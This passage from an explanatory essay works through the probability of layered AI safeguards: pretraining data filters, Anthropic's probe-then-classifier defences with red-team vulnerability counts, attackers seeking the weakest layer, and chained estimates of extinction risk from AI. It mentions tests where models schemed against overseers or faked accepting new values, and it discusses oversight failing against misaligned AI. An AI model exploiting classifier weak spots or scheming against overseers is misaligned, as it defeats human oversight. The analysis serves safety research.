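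One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working after further training on harmless text, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, which circuit breaking prevented. The two methods together gave the best protection overall, although none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt.

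O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because models learn knowledge and tendencies from training data in different ways. A filter can keep out a precise scientific fact because few documents contain it. But a model can be rude or go along with a harmful request without rare knowledge, and it may need examples of such behaviour to learn what to avoid. They present this as a hypothesis, and neither study tested it directly.

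Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, came closer to testing how a filter changes a later layer. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered it out of the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Some filters removed whole documents, and others removed only the medical words and phrases, or *tokens*. They then trained each model to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, the model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. After document filtering, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A similar amount of filtering can therefore help or harm later safety training, depending on whether the filter removes tokens or whole documents.

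Rathi and Radford attribute the contrast with toxicity to the kind of distinction the model has to make. A model that has never learned from medical words can learn to refuse whenever they appear. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a hostile way, so it is harder to recognize for a model that has seen little of it. Consistent with this, their filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer would therefore have less control over a model meant to discuss one filtered subject and refuse another.

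Other work finds that later training can reduce the benefit of a data filter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measured misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend. Filtering out text about AI added only a little to the benefit of training on positive examples, and the gain shrank after post-training. *No Safe Dose* (2026) measured how often image generators produced unsafe pictures. Further training on only safe images raised the rate for every model, however carefully the researchers had filtered the original data.

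The timing of safety data in pretraining may also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found benefits in ordinary use from introducing it at the start or a fifth of the way through.

Filters can also remove examples from later training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicted which examples would cause misalignment and removed them before giving GPT-4.1 further training. The model's misalignment score on an automated audit rose by 0.09, compared with 0.13 without filtering. Removing half of the examples at random led to a rise of 0.21, so using less data can't explain the filter's benefit.

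The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls data filtering effective against some undesired capabilities. The studies above support that for specialized knowledge. For toxicity and other tendencies, a developer can't judge a data filter until later training is finished, because that training can reverse the ranking of two models.

### A cheap first check that passes on a score

A filter can also help the later layer directly. If a first stage that takes little compute sends only suspicious inputs onward, the developer can use much more compute per input in the second stage. The first stage can also pass on its risk score, which gives the second a starting point.

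Anthropic's newer classifiers do both. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a first stage called a linear probe, which calculates a risk score from the internal activity of the chatbot's own model as it writes. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then combined the two scores:

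final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose positive scores indicate harm and the system blocks anything above zero. If the probe gives an exchange +2 and the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks the exchange. Using the classifier's score alone, the system would have allowed it. The same-input test would therefore show that the first stage changed the second stage's decision.

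The combination works well partly because the two stages, a probe and a separate classifier, make different mistakes. Across attempted attacks, their scores were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's also reduced successful attacks more than averaging two classifiers' scores did.

In an earlier version, the first stage was a small classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute removes most of that average.

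Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including the last-generation system, which checked requests and replies separately, and a single classifier that read each reply together with the request. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of them.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
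|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier paper from the same company, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

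The savings are much more certain than the gain in security. If the final system had the same vulnerability rate as the version with two classifiers in stages, testers would still find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. Even at the last-generation system's rate, they would find that few about 12% of the time. The testers' skill and effort also varied. Experts working outside the main test programme found attacks on the version with two classifiers that worked across all the questions.

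When the first stage escalates suspicious inputs instead of blocking them, the inputs it lets through never get a second check. In the thousand-request example, the filter and the later layer would both stop the same 762 harmful requests, and at least one of them would stop 938. A system that blocks only when both agree therefore misses 238 requests instead of 62. To make up for this, the first stage has to flag far more inputs than it would if it blocked them itself. In Anthropic's trial, fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges ended in a refusal.

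Escalation also means that harmful requests are no longer rare among those human reviewers see. In the example of 100,000 requests, 46% of flagged requests are harmful, compared with 0.16% of those the filter passes.

### Senders who look for the weakest spot

The average miss rate describes senders who don't adapt to the safeguards. A determined opponent will choose the kind of input with the best chance of getting past every layer, so the highest miss rate for any kind of input matters more than the average.

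In the thousand-request example, a disguised request has a 50% chance of getting past the later layer alone. The filter that is strong on plain requests passes 60% of disguised ones, so the chance of getting past both falls to 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The average miss rate with this filter is only about 6%. The other filters from that example compare as follows:

| Filter | Average miss rate | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Sender's best chance |
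|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Strong on plain requests | 6.2% | 0.25% | 30% | 30% |
| Strong on disguised requests | 2.9% | 3% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Weak on both | 8.6% | 4.5% | 25% | 25% |

The filter that is strong on plain requests does better than the weak one against ordinary traffic, but worse against an opponent who knows what works. The filter that is strong on disguised requests does best in both cases, because no kind of request has a good chance of succeeding with that filter in place.

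Senders who can keep trying do better still. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of five attempts succeeds 83% of the time. If the chance is 3%, that falls to 14%. Low odds also force senders to make more attempts, which gives the operator more chances to notice them.

Ordinary senders may also change their behaviour when a safeguard stops them. If about 262 of the 800 people who sent plain requests responded to the filter that is strong on plain requests by disguising them, the number getting through would rise from 62 to 140, the same as with no filter. But the later layer's refusals could prompt the same response. If equally many people disguised their requests with and without the filter, fewer requests would still get through with it. The filter would let more requests through only if it led many more people to disguise them than the later layer's refusals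 would.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that deliberate attacks still involve uncertainty, because attackers don't know everything about the system and its owner doesn't know what they will try next. They conclude that probability is useful against such attacks, though some security specialists doubt it. They apply the covariance formula to two programs that detect network intrusions. Because attackers control the mix of attacks, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each program separately for every type of attack instead of reporting one average.

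Even if nobody knows how the layers' misses overlap within a type, the share of that type that gets past both layers can't exceed the smaller of their two miss rates. With the filter that is strong on disguised requests, the smaller rate is 5% for both types, so at most 5% of requests can get through, whatever mix the senders choose. With the filter that is strong on plain requests, the limit for disguised requests is 50%, the same as with no filter.

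Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise making each layer especially strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others. Physical distance, for example, protects against only some threats. Servers in different cities are unlikely to flood at the same time, and a burglar would have to break into each one, but a flaw in software they all share exposes every server at once.

Some critics of layered AI safety argue that measured correlations are irrelevant against an intelligent opponent, who can make layers fail together even if they rarely do so by chance. These critics prefer one very strong layer to several weak ones. They are right that a low average correlation guarantees little. Two layers could look independent on a thousand test requests and still both miss every request of a kind the test left out. Such requests might be too rare in normal traffic to affect the average,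 but an opponent who discovered them would succeed every time.

The overlap between layers still matters. Suppose each of two layers misses 50% of one type of request and 5% of another, and the layers fail independently within each type. An opponent's best chance of getting past both is 25% if the layers are weak on the same type and 2.5% if they are weak on different types. A single layer that misses 10% of each type would be better than the first pair and worse than the second.

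Attacking each safeguard separately made Alotaibi and Ahmed's stacks look safer than they were. A developer who expects determined opponents should therefore have testers attack the assembled system, searching for inputs that get past every safeguard, and report the testers' success rate on the kind of request where it was highest.

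## Chains of protection against catastrophe

Extinction can happen at most once, so nobody can count how often humanity's protections against it fail, whereas an operator can count how many of a thousand harmful requests get past a filter. A probability in an argument about extinction is therefore a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects an outcome given what they know. People multiply these probabilities along a chain of protections much as they multiply miss rates. They can go wrong in a similar way, because the failure of one protection is evidence that they have misjudged the others.

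### Shared ignorance

Suppose two layers of protection stand between humanity and a catastrophe. Each has a 1% chance of failing if scientists understand the danger correctly and a 50% chance if they don't. In either case, the two layers fail independently. The scientists think there is a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the danger. Each layer's marginal chance of failing is then

(90% × 1%) + (10% × 50%) = 5.9%

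and the chance that both fail is

(90% × 1% × 1%) + (10% × 50% × 50%) = 2.51%

Multiplying 5.9% by 5.9% gives 0.35%, about a seventh of the correct figure, 2.51%. If the first layer has failed, the chance that the second fails too is 2.51/5.9, or about 43%.

The first layer's failure doesn't weaken the second layer, but it changes how likely the scientists should think it is that they have misunderstood the danger. Misunderstanding accounts for 5 of the 5.9 percentage points in the first layer's chance of failure, so a failure raises the probability of a misunderstanding from 10% to about 85%. Success is weaker evidence, lowering that probability only to about 5%.

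Eckhardt and Lee's formula for separately written programs also gives 2.51%. Here the two possible states of the scientists' knowledge replace easy and hard inputs, and the variance between them accounts for the 2.16 points that multiplication leaves out. An operator who suspects that some requests are harder than others can check by collecting more requests. The scientists cannot check their 10% this way because it is a judgement and they have only one world to observe.

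Making both layers ten times as reliable in the case where the scientists are right lowers the chance that all the layers fail only from 2.51% to 2.50%. Adding a third layer of the same kind lowers it to 1.25%. But adding a third layer that has a 10% chance of failing whether or not the scientists are right lowers it to 0.25%, even though this layer looks worse than the others on its own.

### Prevention, response and resilience

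*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides humanity's protections into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and recover. For example, prevention fails if terrorists release an engineered virus, response fails if the virus spreads around the world, and resilience fails if it also reaches the submarine crews and isolated communities that might otherwise have survived.

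The chance *p* that a particular danger causes extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery. Because *g* and *e* are conditional on the earlier layers having failed, the formula is correct however strongly the layers depend on each other. In the example of the two layers, the right numbers to multiply are 5.9% and 43%.

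Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the formula to decide where to spend money. Halving any of the three chances halves *p*, so they advise comparing how easily each can be halved. If *c* is 10%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 2%, then *p* is 0.1%. Taking one percentage point off *c* would cut *p* by a tenth, while taking one off *e* would cut it in half.

When a catastrophe is almost certain to get past a layer, that chance is often hard to halve. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, little could stop the damage from becoming global, so money for response would do less good than money for deflecting asteroids or storing food. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, a large budget should usually be split among them, because each layer has a limited number of cheap improvements. A small budget may run out before one layer's cheap improvements do, so it can be best to spend it all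 on that layer.

The halving rule assumes that the other two chances stay the same, but they may change if prevention stops some kinds of catastrophe more often than others. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a slow catastrophe and a 10% chance of a fast one. Response fails against 10% of slow catastrophes and 90% of fast ones, so *g* is 50% and the chance of a global catastrophe is 10%. A prevention programme that stops every slow catastrophe halves *c* but raises *g* to 90%, so the chance of a global catastrophe falls only to 9%. A programme that stops every fast catastrophe also halves *c*, but it lowers *g* to 10%, so the chance of a global catastrophe falls to 1%.

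Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between layers. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, could slow research on a treatment. They also discuss conditions that weaken several layers at once. A regional war might damage the international cooperation that both prevention and response need. Before the deadliest accident in aviation history, a terrorist attack at one airport sent extra traffic to another. The congestion forced the second airport to give up its usual precaution of separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two planes collided on the runway.

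Some dangers may not pass through the three layers at all. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider a broader set of outcomes that includes the permanent collapse of civilization and the permanent loss of human influence over its future. People might lose that influence gradually, by handing more and more decisions to AI, without any sudden catastrophe. The total risk is therefore

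(chance of catastrophe × chance that it has a permanent outcome) + chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe

If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a tenth of catastrophes end this way, the first term is 1%. If the second term is 2%, the total is 3%, and even a perfect recovery plan would remove only a third of that total. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery, so their collapse could weaken both.

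### Four survival stories

Most arguments about AI and extinction list the steps that would lead to disaster. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, list the ways humanity might avoid it. They start from an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

They use "destroy" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They consider the next few thousand years. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe two ways each could be false.

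Under a *technical plateau*, the first premise fails because the science is too hard. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, since AI systems may help build better ones. They also argue that AI of roughly human ability could be dangerous if millions of copies ran much of the economy and its weapons.

Under a *cultural plateau*, the first premise fails because humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful. The main obstacle to such a ban is that developers are in a race. Each would gain a great deal from success while everyone shares the danger, and a developer who stops leaves rivals free to continue.

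In the *alignment* story, powerful AI exists but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. It needn't be benevolent, since an AI interested only in mathematics might leave people alone. But even an indifferent AI might compete with people for energy and materials, or resist their attempts to control it. If indifferent AIs left for space, companies would keep building new ones until they had some they could use.

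In the *oversight* story, some powerful AIs have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable those AIs. Cappelen and colleagues object that every check has some chance of failing and that small risks add up over thousands of years. They also expect periods when AI gains new abilities faster than people learn to control them.

How much small risks add up depends on what they have in common. If the chance of destruction is 0.1% a year and each year is independent, the chance over 3,000 years is about 95%. But if the 0.1% is an average of a 10% chance that oversight has a flaw that makes the yearly risk 1% and a 90% chance that it is completely safe, the chance over 3,000 years is about 10%. Uncertainty about a shared flaw therefore lowers the total risk when a single failure in any year is enough, but raises it when every layer has to fail. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this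 by saying that risks accumulate if they are not perfectly correlated.

To estimate the chance of destruction, they treat the stories as four slices of Swiss cheese. They multiply the chance that there is no technical plateau by the chance that there is no cultural plateau given that, and so on. They illustrate the method with five imaginary people, who give each story the following chances of succeeding if the earlier stories have failed:

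| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. The coins may be biased, and humanity's chance of survival depends on each coin's chance of landing tails if people have to toss it.

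Multiplying these conditional chances is valid even if the stories aren't independent, but the chances are hard to estimate. The moderate optimist's 50% for oversight has to apply to a world in which AI has become extremely powerful, nobody has managed to ban it, and its goals threaten humanity. Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the four stories structurally independent, but they also say that a conflict between AI and humanity would make both alignment and oversight harder. Someone who pictures oversight in more ordinary conditions will probably give it too high a chance.

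Two of the paper's calculations contain errors. A person who gives each story a chance between 5% and 25% should put the risk of destruction between about 32% and 81%, but the paper gives the lower figure as 24%. The paper also says the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio between their estimates of the chance of destruction. Their estimates of the chance of survival are 99.99% and 34.4%, which differ by a factor of about three.

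Neither slip affects the main conclusion, that the risk is significant and probably at least 5%. Someone who is 80% confident that one of the plateaus will occur must still be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will succeed in the other 20% of cases to keep the total risk below 5%.

Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replies that their objections don't justify a low chance of alignment. Nation-states also have goals that conflict with those of many people, yet this alone is a poor reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Similarly, an AI might seek some power to achieve its goals, but not so much that it would destroy humanity to get it. Raising the moderate optimist's chance of alignment from 50% to 90% would lower the total risk from 6.25% to 1.25%.

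In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics*, Cappelen and colleagues answer that states keep the peace partly because they can hurt each other, and humanity might have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that nation-states might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe at some point in thousands of years. They also cite newer tests in which AI models schemed against their overseers or pretended to have accepted new values. These tests are evidence against near-certainty that alignment will succeed, but they don't establish how likely it is to succeed for systems that could destroy humanity.

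### Whether oversight depends on alignment

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the 6.25% is too low because people would probably use AI to oversee AI. He divides oversight into two kinds: O1, which relies on aligned AI, and O2, which doesn't. If alignment has failed, only O2 is left. Starting from a 50% chance that oversight works, and with no reason to favour either kind, he removes half of it. Oversight then has a 25% chance of working and a 75% chance of failing, so the risk becomes

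0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Grossi describes this as an increase of roughly 33%. It is an increase of 50%, since 9.375 is one and a half times 6.25.

Grossi assumes that O1 is certain to work if AI is aligned, or P(O1|*A*) = 1, where *A* stands for alignment. He then infers that O1 can't work without alignment, or P(O1|not *A*) = 0. This doesn't follow, because a condition that guarantees a result may not be the only way to get it. The second statement is still true, because Grossi defines O1 as oversight that presupposes aligned AI.

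The larger problem is that Cappelen and colleagues' 50% was already conditional on alignment having failed. O1 contributes nothing to that figure, so the risk stays at 6.25%.

Perhaps Grossi's 50% is oversight's overall chance of working, averaged over the cases where alignment succeeds and those where it fails. His assumptions then give yet another figure for the risk, 12.5%. O1 works exactly when alignment succeeds, which has a 50% chance. That accounts for all of oversight's 50%, so oversight never works when alignment fails.

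The objection is still a useful warning about how people choose their estimates. Someone may estimate a 50% chance that oversight would work because they imagine reliable AI assistants watching for trouble. If alignment has failed, those assistants might be part of the trouble, so the estimate should be lower. Dung and Mai also found a shared weakness of this kind when they compared alignment techniques. How much lower the estimate should be depends on how well people could oversee AI without trusting any of it, and splitting 50% into equal parts can't determine that.

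Grossi illustrates the dependence with a castaway whom either of two companies might rescue. If the first company sends no boat, it probably has none nearby. If the second company might have learned of the castaway from one of the first company's boats, the first company's failure makes rescue by the second less likely too.

### Stories missing from the list

The calculation also assumes that humanity is destroyed whenever all four stories fail. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung objects that people may overlook other ways to survive. His example is a world with many superhuman AIs, some or all misaligned. None can seize control because the others would stop it, much as no single person today can conquer everyone else. Cappelen and colleagues counted such cases as oversight, but humans in this world might not be overseeing anything.

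Leaving out a survival story makes the estimated risk too high. If humanity has a 20% chance of surviving in some other way after all four stories fail, the moderate optimist's estimate falls from 6.25% to 5%. Dung therefore treats the method's result as an upper bound. The traditional method of listing routes to disaster gives a lower bound, because people may overlook some routes. He recommends using both methods. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

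The bounds hold only if the probabilities used to calculate them are right. Someone who overrates the chance of alignment can underestimate the risk even if they leave out other survival stories, because those omissions may not raise the estimate enough to offset the error.

Adding an entry for "other survival stories" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can judge the chance of something they haven't thought of. Grossi shows that the result would be arbitrary. Giving this entry a 50% chance of success halves the risk from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If the entry actually contained four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the risk would instead be 0.39%.

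Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is never complete, but it covers most of the usual reasons. This comparison favors their method, because people have seen many friends miss parties, while nobody has seen humanity live alongside extremely powerful AI.

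Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add a world of many AIs as a fifth story, and they suggest it might be safer than a world with one dominant AI. If one AI controls everything, humanity's survival depends on whether that AI is aligned. If there are many and some are aligned, the aligned ones might bargain for a share of the world's resources on humanity's behalf. But they also note that the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, that it might be easy for misaligned AIs to destroy humanity anyway, and that aligned AIs might be less capable than the rest.

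The simple version also assumes that some AIs will be aligned even if others aren't. If developers train them all by the same flawed method, they might all be misaligned, and having many AIs would then protect humanity only if they kept each other in check.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which implied an overall chance of less than 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same estimates implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but his chance in prediction markets was about 74%.

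Yudkowsky (2016) uses this example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to argue that people who divide an event into stages tend to underestimate its probability. He attributes this to three mistakes: using marginal probabilities where conditional ones are needed, avoiding very high probabilities for any stage, and ignoring ways for the event to happen without passing through every stage.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes the first point at length. To judge a late stage, a forecaster must assume that every earlier stage has happened and ask what the world would then be like. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead pictured Trump as he seemed at the start. Winning many primaries would have shown that the original view of Trump's chances was wrong. The scientists who use 5.9% twice make the same mistake, because they judge the second layer as if the first had not failed.

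The second mistake is common among people who have learned to distrust confident predictions. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the *Multiple stage fallacy*, a total near 75% requires about an 80% chance at one remaining stage and 90% at the other. These probabilities may sound overconfident, but a forecaster who refuses to go that high can make any event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

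When each stage in a chain is the failure of one protection, the fallacy makes catastrophe look less likely than it is. Suppose someone lists ten protections and gives each an 80% chance of failing. Multiplying these gives an 11% chance that all ten fail. But if the first two failures would be evidence that such protections seldom work, each of the other eight might then have a 95% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail would be about 42%.

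Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned in stages and advises others not to. The worst example he gives is a web page that breaks down the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Avoiding stages altogether seems too strong a remedy, because multiplying conditional chances is justified by a theorem of probability. A forecaster who gives up on stages still needs another way to estimate the chance, and stages at least let others see which step they disagree with.

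In a dispute about extinction from AI, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends this kind of reasoning. He thinks a prediction of doom that depends on several controversial steps deserves some scepticism for that reason. He distinguishes such a prediction from Silver's case, where someone who had passed the first few stages was very likely to pass the rest. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies that telling yourself to assume the earlier stages doesn't guarantee that you have done so. This is a fair reason to check the estimates, but it doesn't show which way they are wrong.

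The same disagreement appears in the discussion of *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critical review of a book that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI. According to the review, even a 90% chance that things go wrong at each stage gives only a 59% chance that they go wrong at all five. A commenter objects that mistakes in the five estimates are probably correlated. If each 90% figure is conditional on the earlier stages having gone wrong, 59% is correct whatever the correlation. If the figures are marginal, the true probability could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how much the failures coincide.

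One practical safeguard is to list the main things that people might have misunderstood and do the multiplication separately for each possibility. The scientists in the earlier example would calculate the chance that both layers fail if they are right (0.01%) and if they are wrong (25%), then take the weighted average. This gives 2.51% without anyone having to guess the 43% directly. The method still leaves out misunderstandings that nobody has thought of.

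*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a forecaster can also make an event look too likely. Someone who lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10% chance gets a total of 65%. If all ten routes depend on the same mistaken assumption about AI, they might all lead to disaster or all fail to, and the total would be 10%. Slightly overestimating the probability of each route also raises the total substantially when the list is long. A list of routes gives the lower bound Dung wants only if its author avoids these errors.

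### Whether preventing small accidents can backfire

Filters sometimes change the layers that come after them. Cappelen and colleagues think that preventing accidents might lower humanity's chance of banning dangerous AI. In what they call the Crucial Scenario, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody acts to stop AI from becoming more powerful. In 2040, developers release a system that can get past the 2030 technology, and it destroys humanity.

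In this story the safety technology acts as a filter, and a ban is a later layer. People impose the ban only if they are frightened enough, and the technology blocks the accident that would have frightened them. The airship industry never recovered from the *Hindenburg* disaster, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made it much harder to build nuclear reactors. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect.

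Whether prevention raises the total risk depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose an accident would raise the chance of a lasting ban from 10% to 30%, and the chance of destruction without a ban is 20%. The risk of destruction is then 18% if people prevent the accident and 14% if they don't. But if the technology that prevents the accident also makes later systems somewhat safer, reducing the risk without a ban from 20% to 15%, then prevention saves the city and brings the total risk to 13.5%, slightly below the 14% without prevention.

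Cappelen and colleagues recommend *accident leveraging*, which means working to turn an accident into a ban once it has occurred. They stress in their replies that this doesn't include causing accidents. Nor do they conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing any particular one avoids the direct harm and may barely change the chance of a ban. But they think accident leveraging may favour laws that make companies pay for accidents over laws that require a licence before release, because licences would prevent more accidents. That preference is harder to separate from letting accidents happen, because a government that chose a law for preventing fewer accidents would be accepting some of the harm.

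Accidents are also an unreliable route to a ban. Car crashes kill over a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, yet no country has banned cars. A small accident may change nothing, while a very large one is less likely and would be terrible. People may also blame a careless operator or fix the one feature that went wrong instead of supporting a ban. Even the successful bans have lasted only decades, and Cappelen and colleagues are asking for one that lasts thousands of years.

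Two other critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggest that mass unemployment from automation would be a more likely trigger. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it. Past unrest over machines, such as the Luddite protests in England, mostly just delayed their adoption, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unrest in one country would also do little to stop AI development in another. And rapid automation could make a ban harder, because giving up AI would be costly for an economy that depends on it.

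A failed ban might weaken the later layers. Grossi imagines that governments cut funding for AI research after an accident, but someone builds powerful AI anyway, largely by letting AI improve itself. People would then have to control it with outdated methods. He thinks something similar happened with nuclear power, where the loss of funding after accidents slowed the development of safer reactors. A conditional estimate for oversight can include this effect only if the person making it considers how the ban failed.

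Cappelen and Hawthorne, with the philosopher Josh Dever, have made a more general argument against safety measures that doesn't depend on bans. Its premises are that safety measures will eventually fail, that they allow AI to become more powerful in the meantime, and that a more powerful AI does more damage when it fails. Delaying the failure then makes it worse, as a climber who gets higher before slipping has further to fall. The reason for expecting eventual failure is the same one given against the oversight story: every check is fallible, and small risks add up over time.

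The argument depends mainly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every year. A measure that only delays a certain failure by three years makes the damage eight times as great. If the delay also gives people time to find a lasting solution, expected damage falls only if their chance of finding one is above seven in eight. This high threshold depends on the damage continuing to double. Once a failure would destroy humanity, additional power can't make it much worse, and delay gives people extra years of life and more time to find a solution. Some safety measures, such as limits on the power of new systems, also prevent the growth that the argument assumes.

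The Crucial Scenario also has a simpler remedy. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban, and an AI system that almost destroyed a city would be very alarming. The filter removes that warning only if nobody investigates and publicizes what it stopped. Developers could keep the filter and still give governments the evidence, just as a chatbot company can block a request and record what would have happened without the filter.
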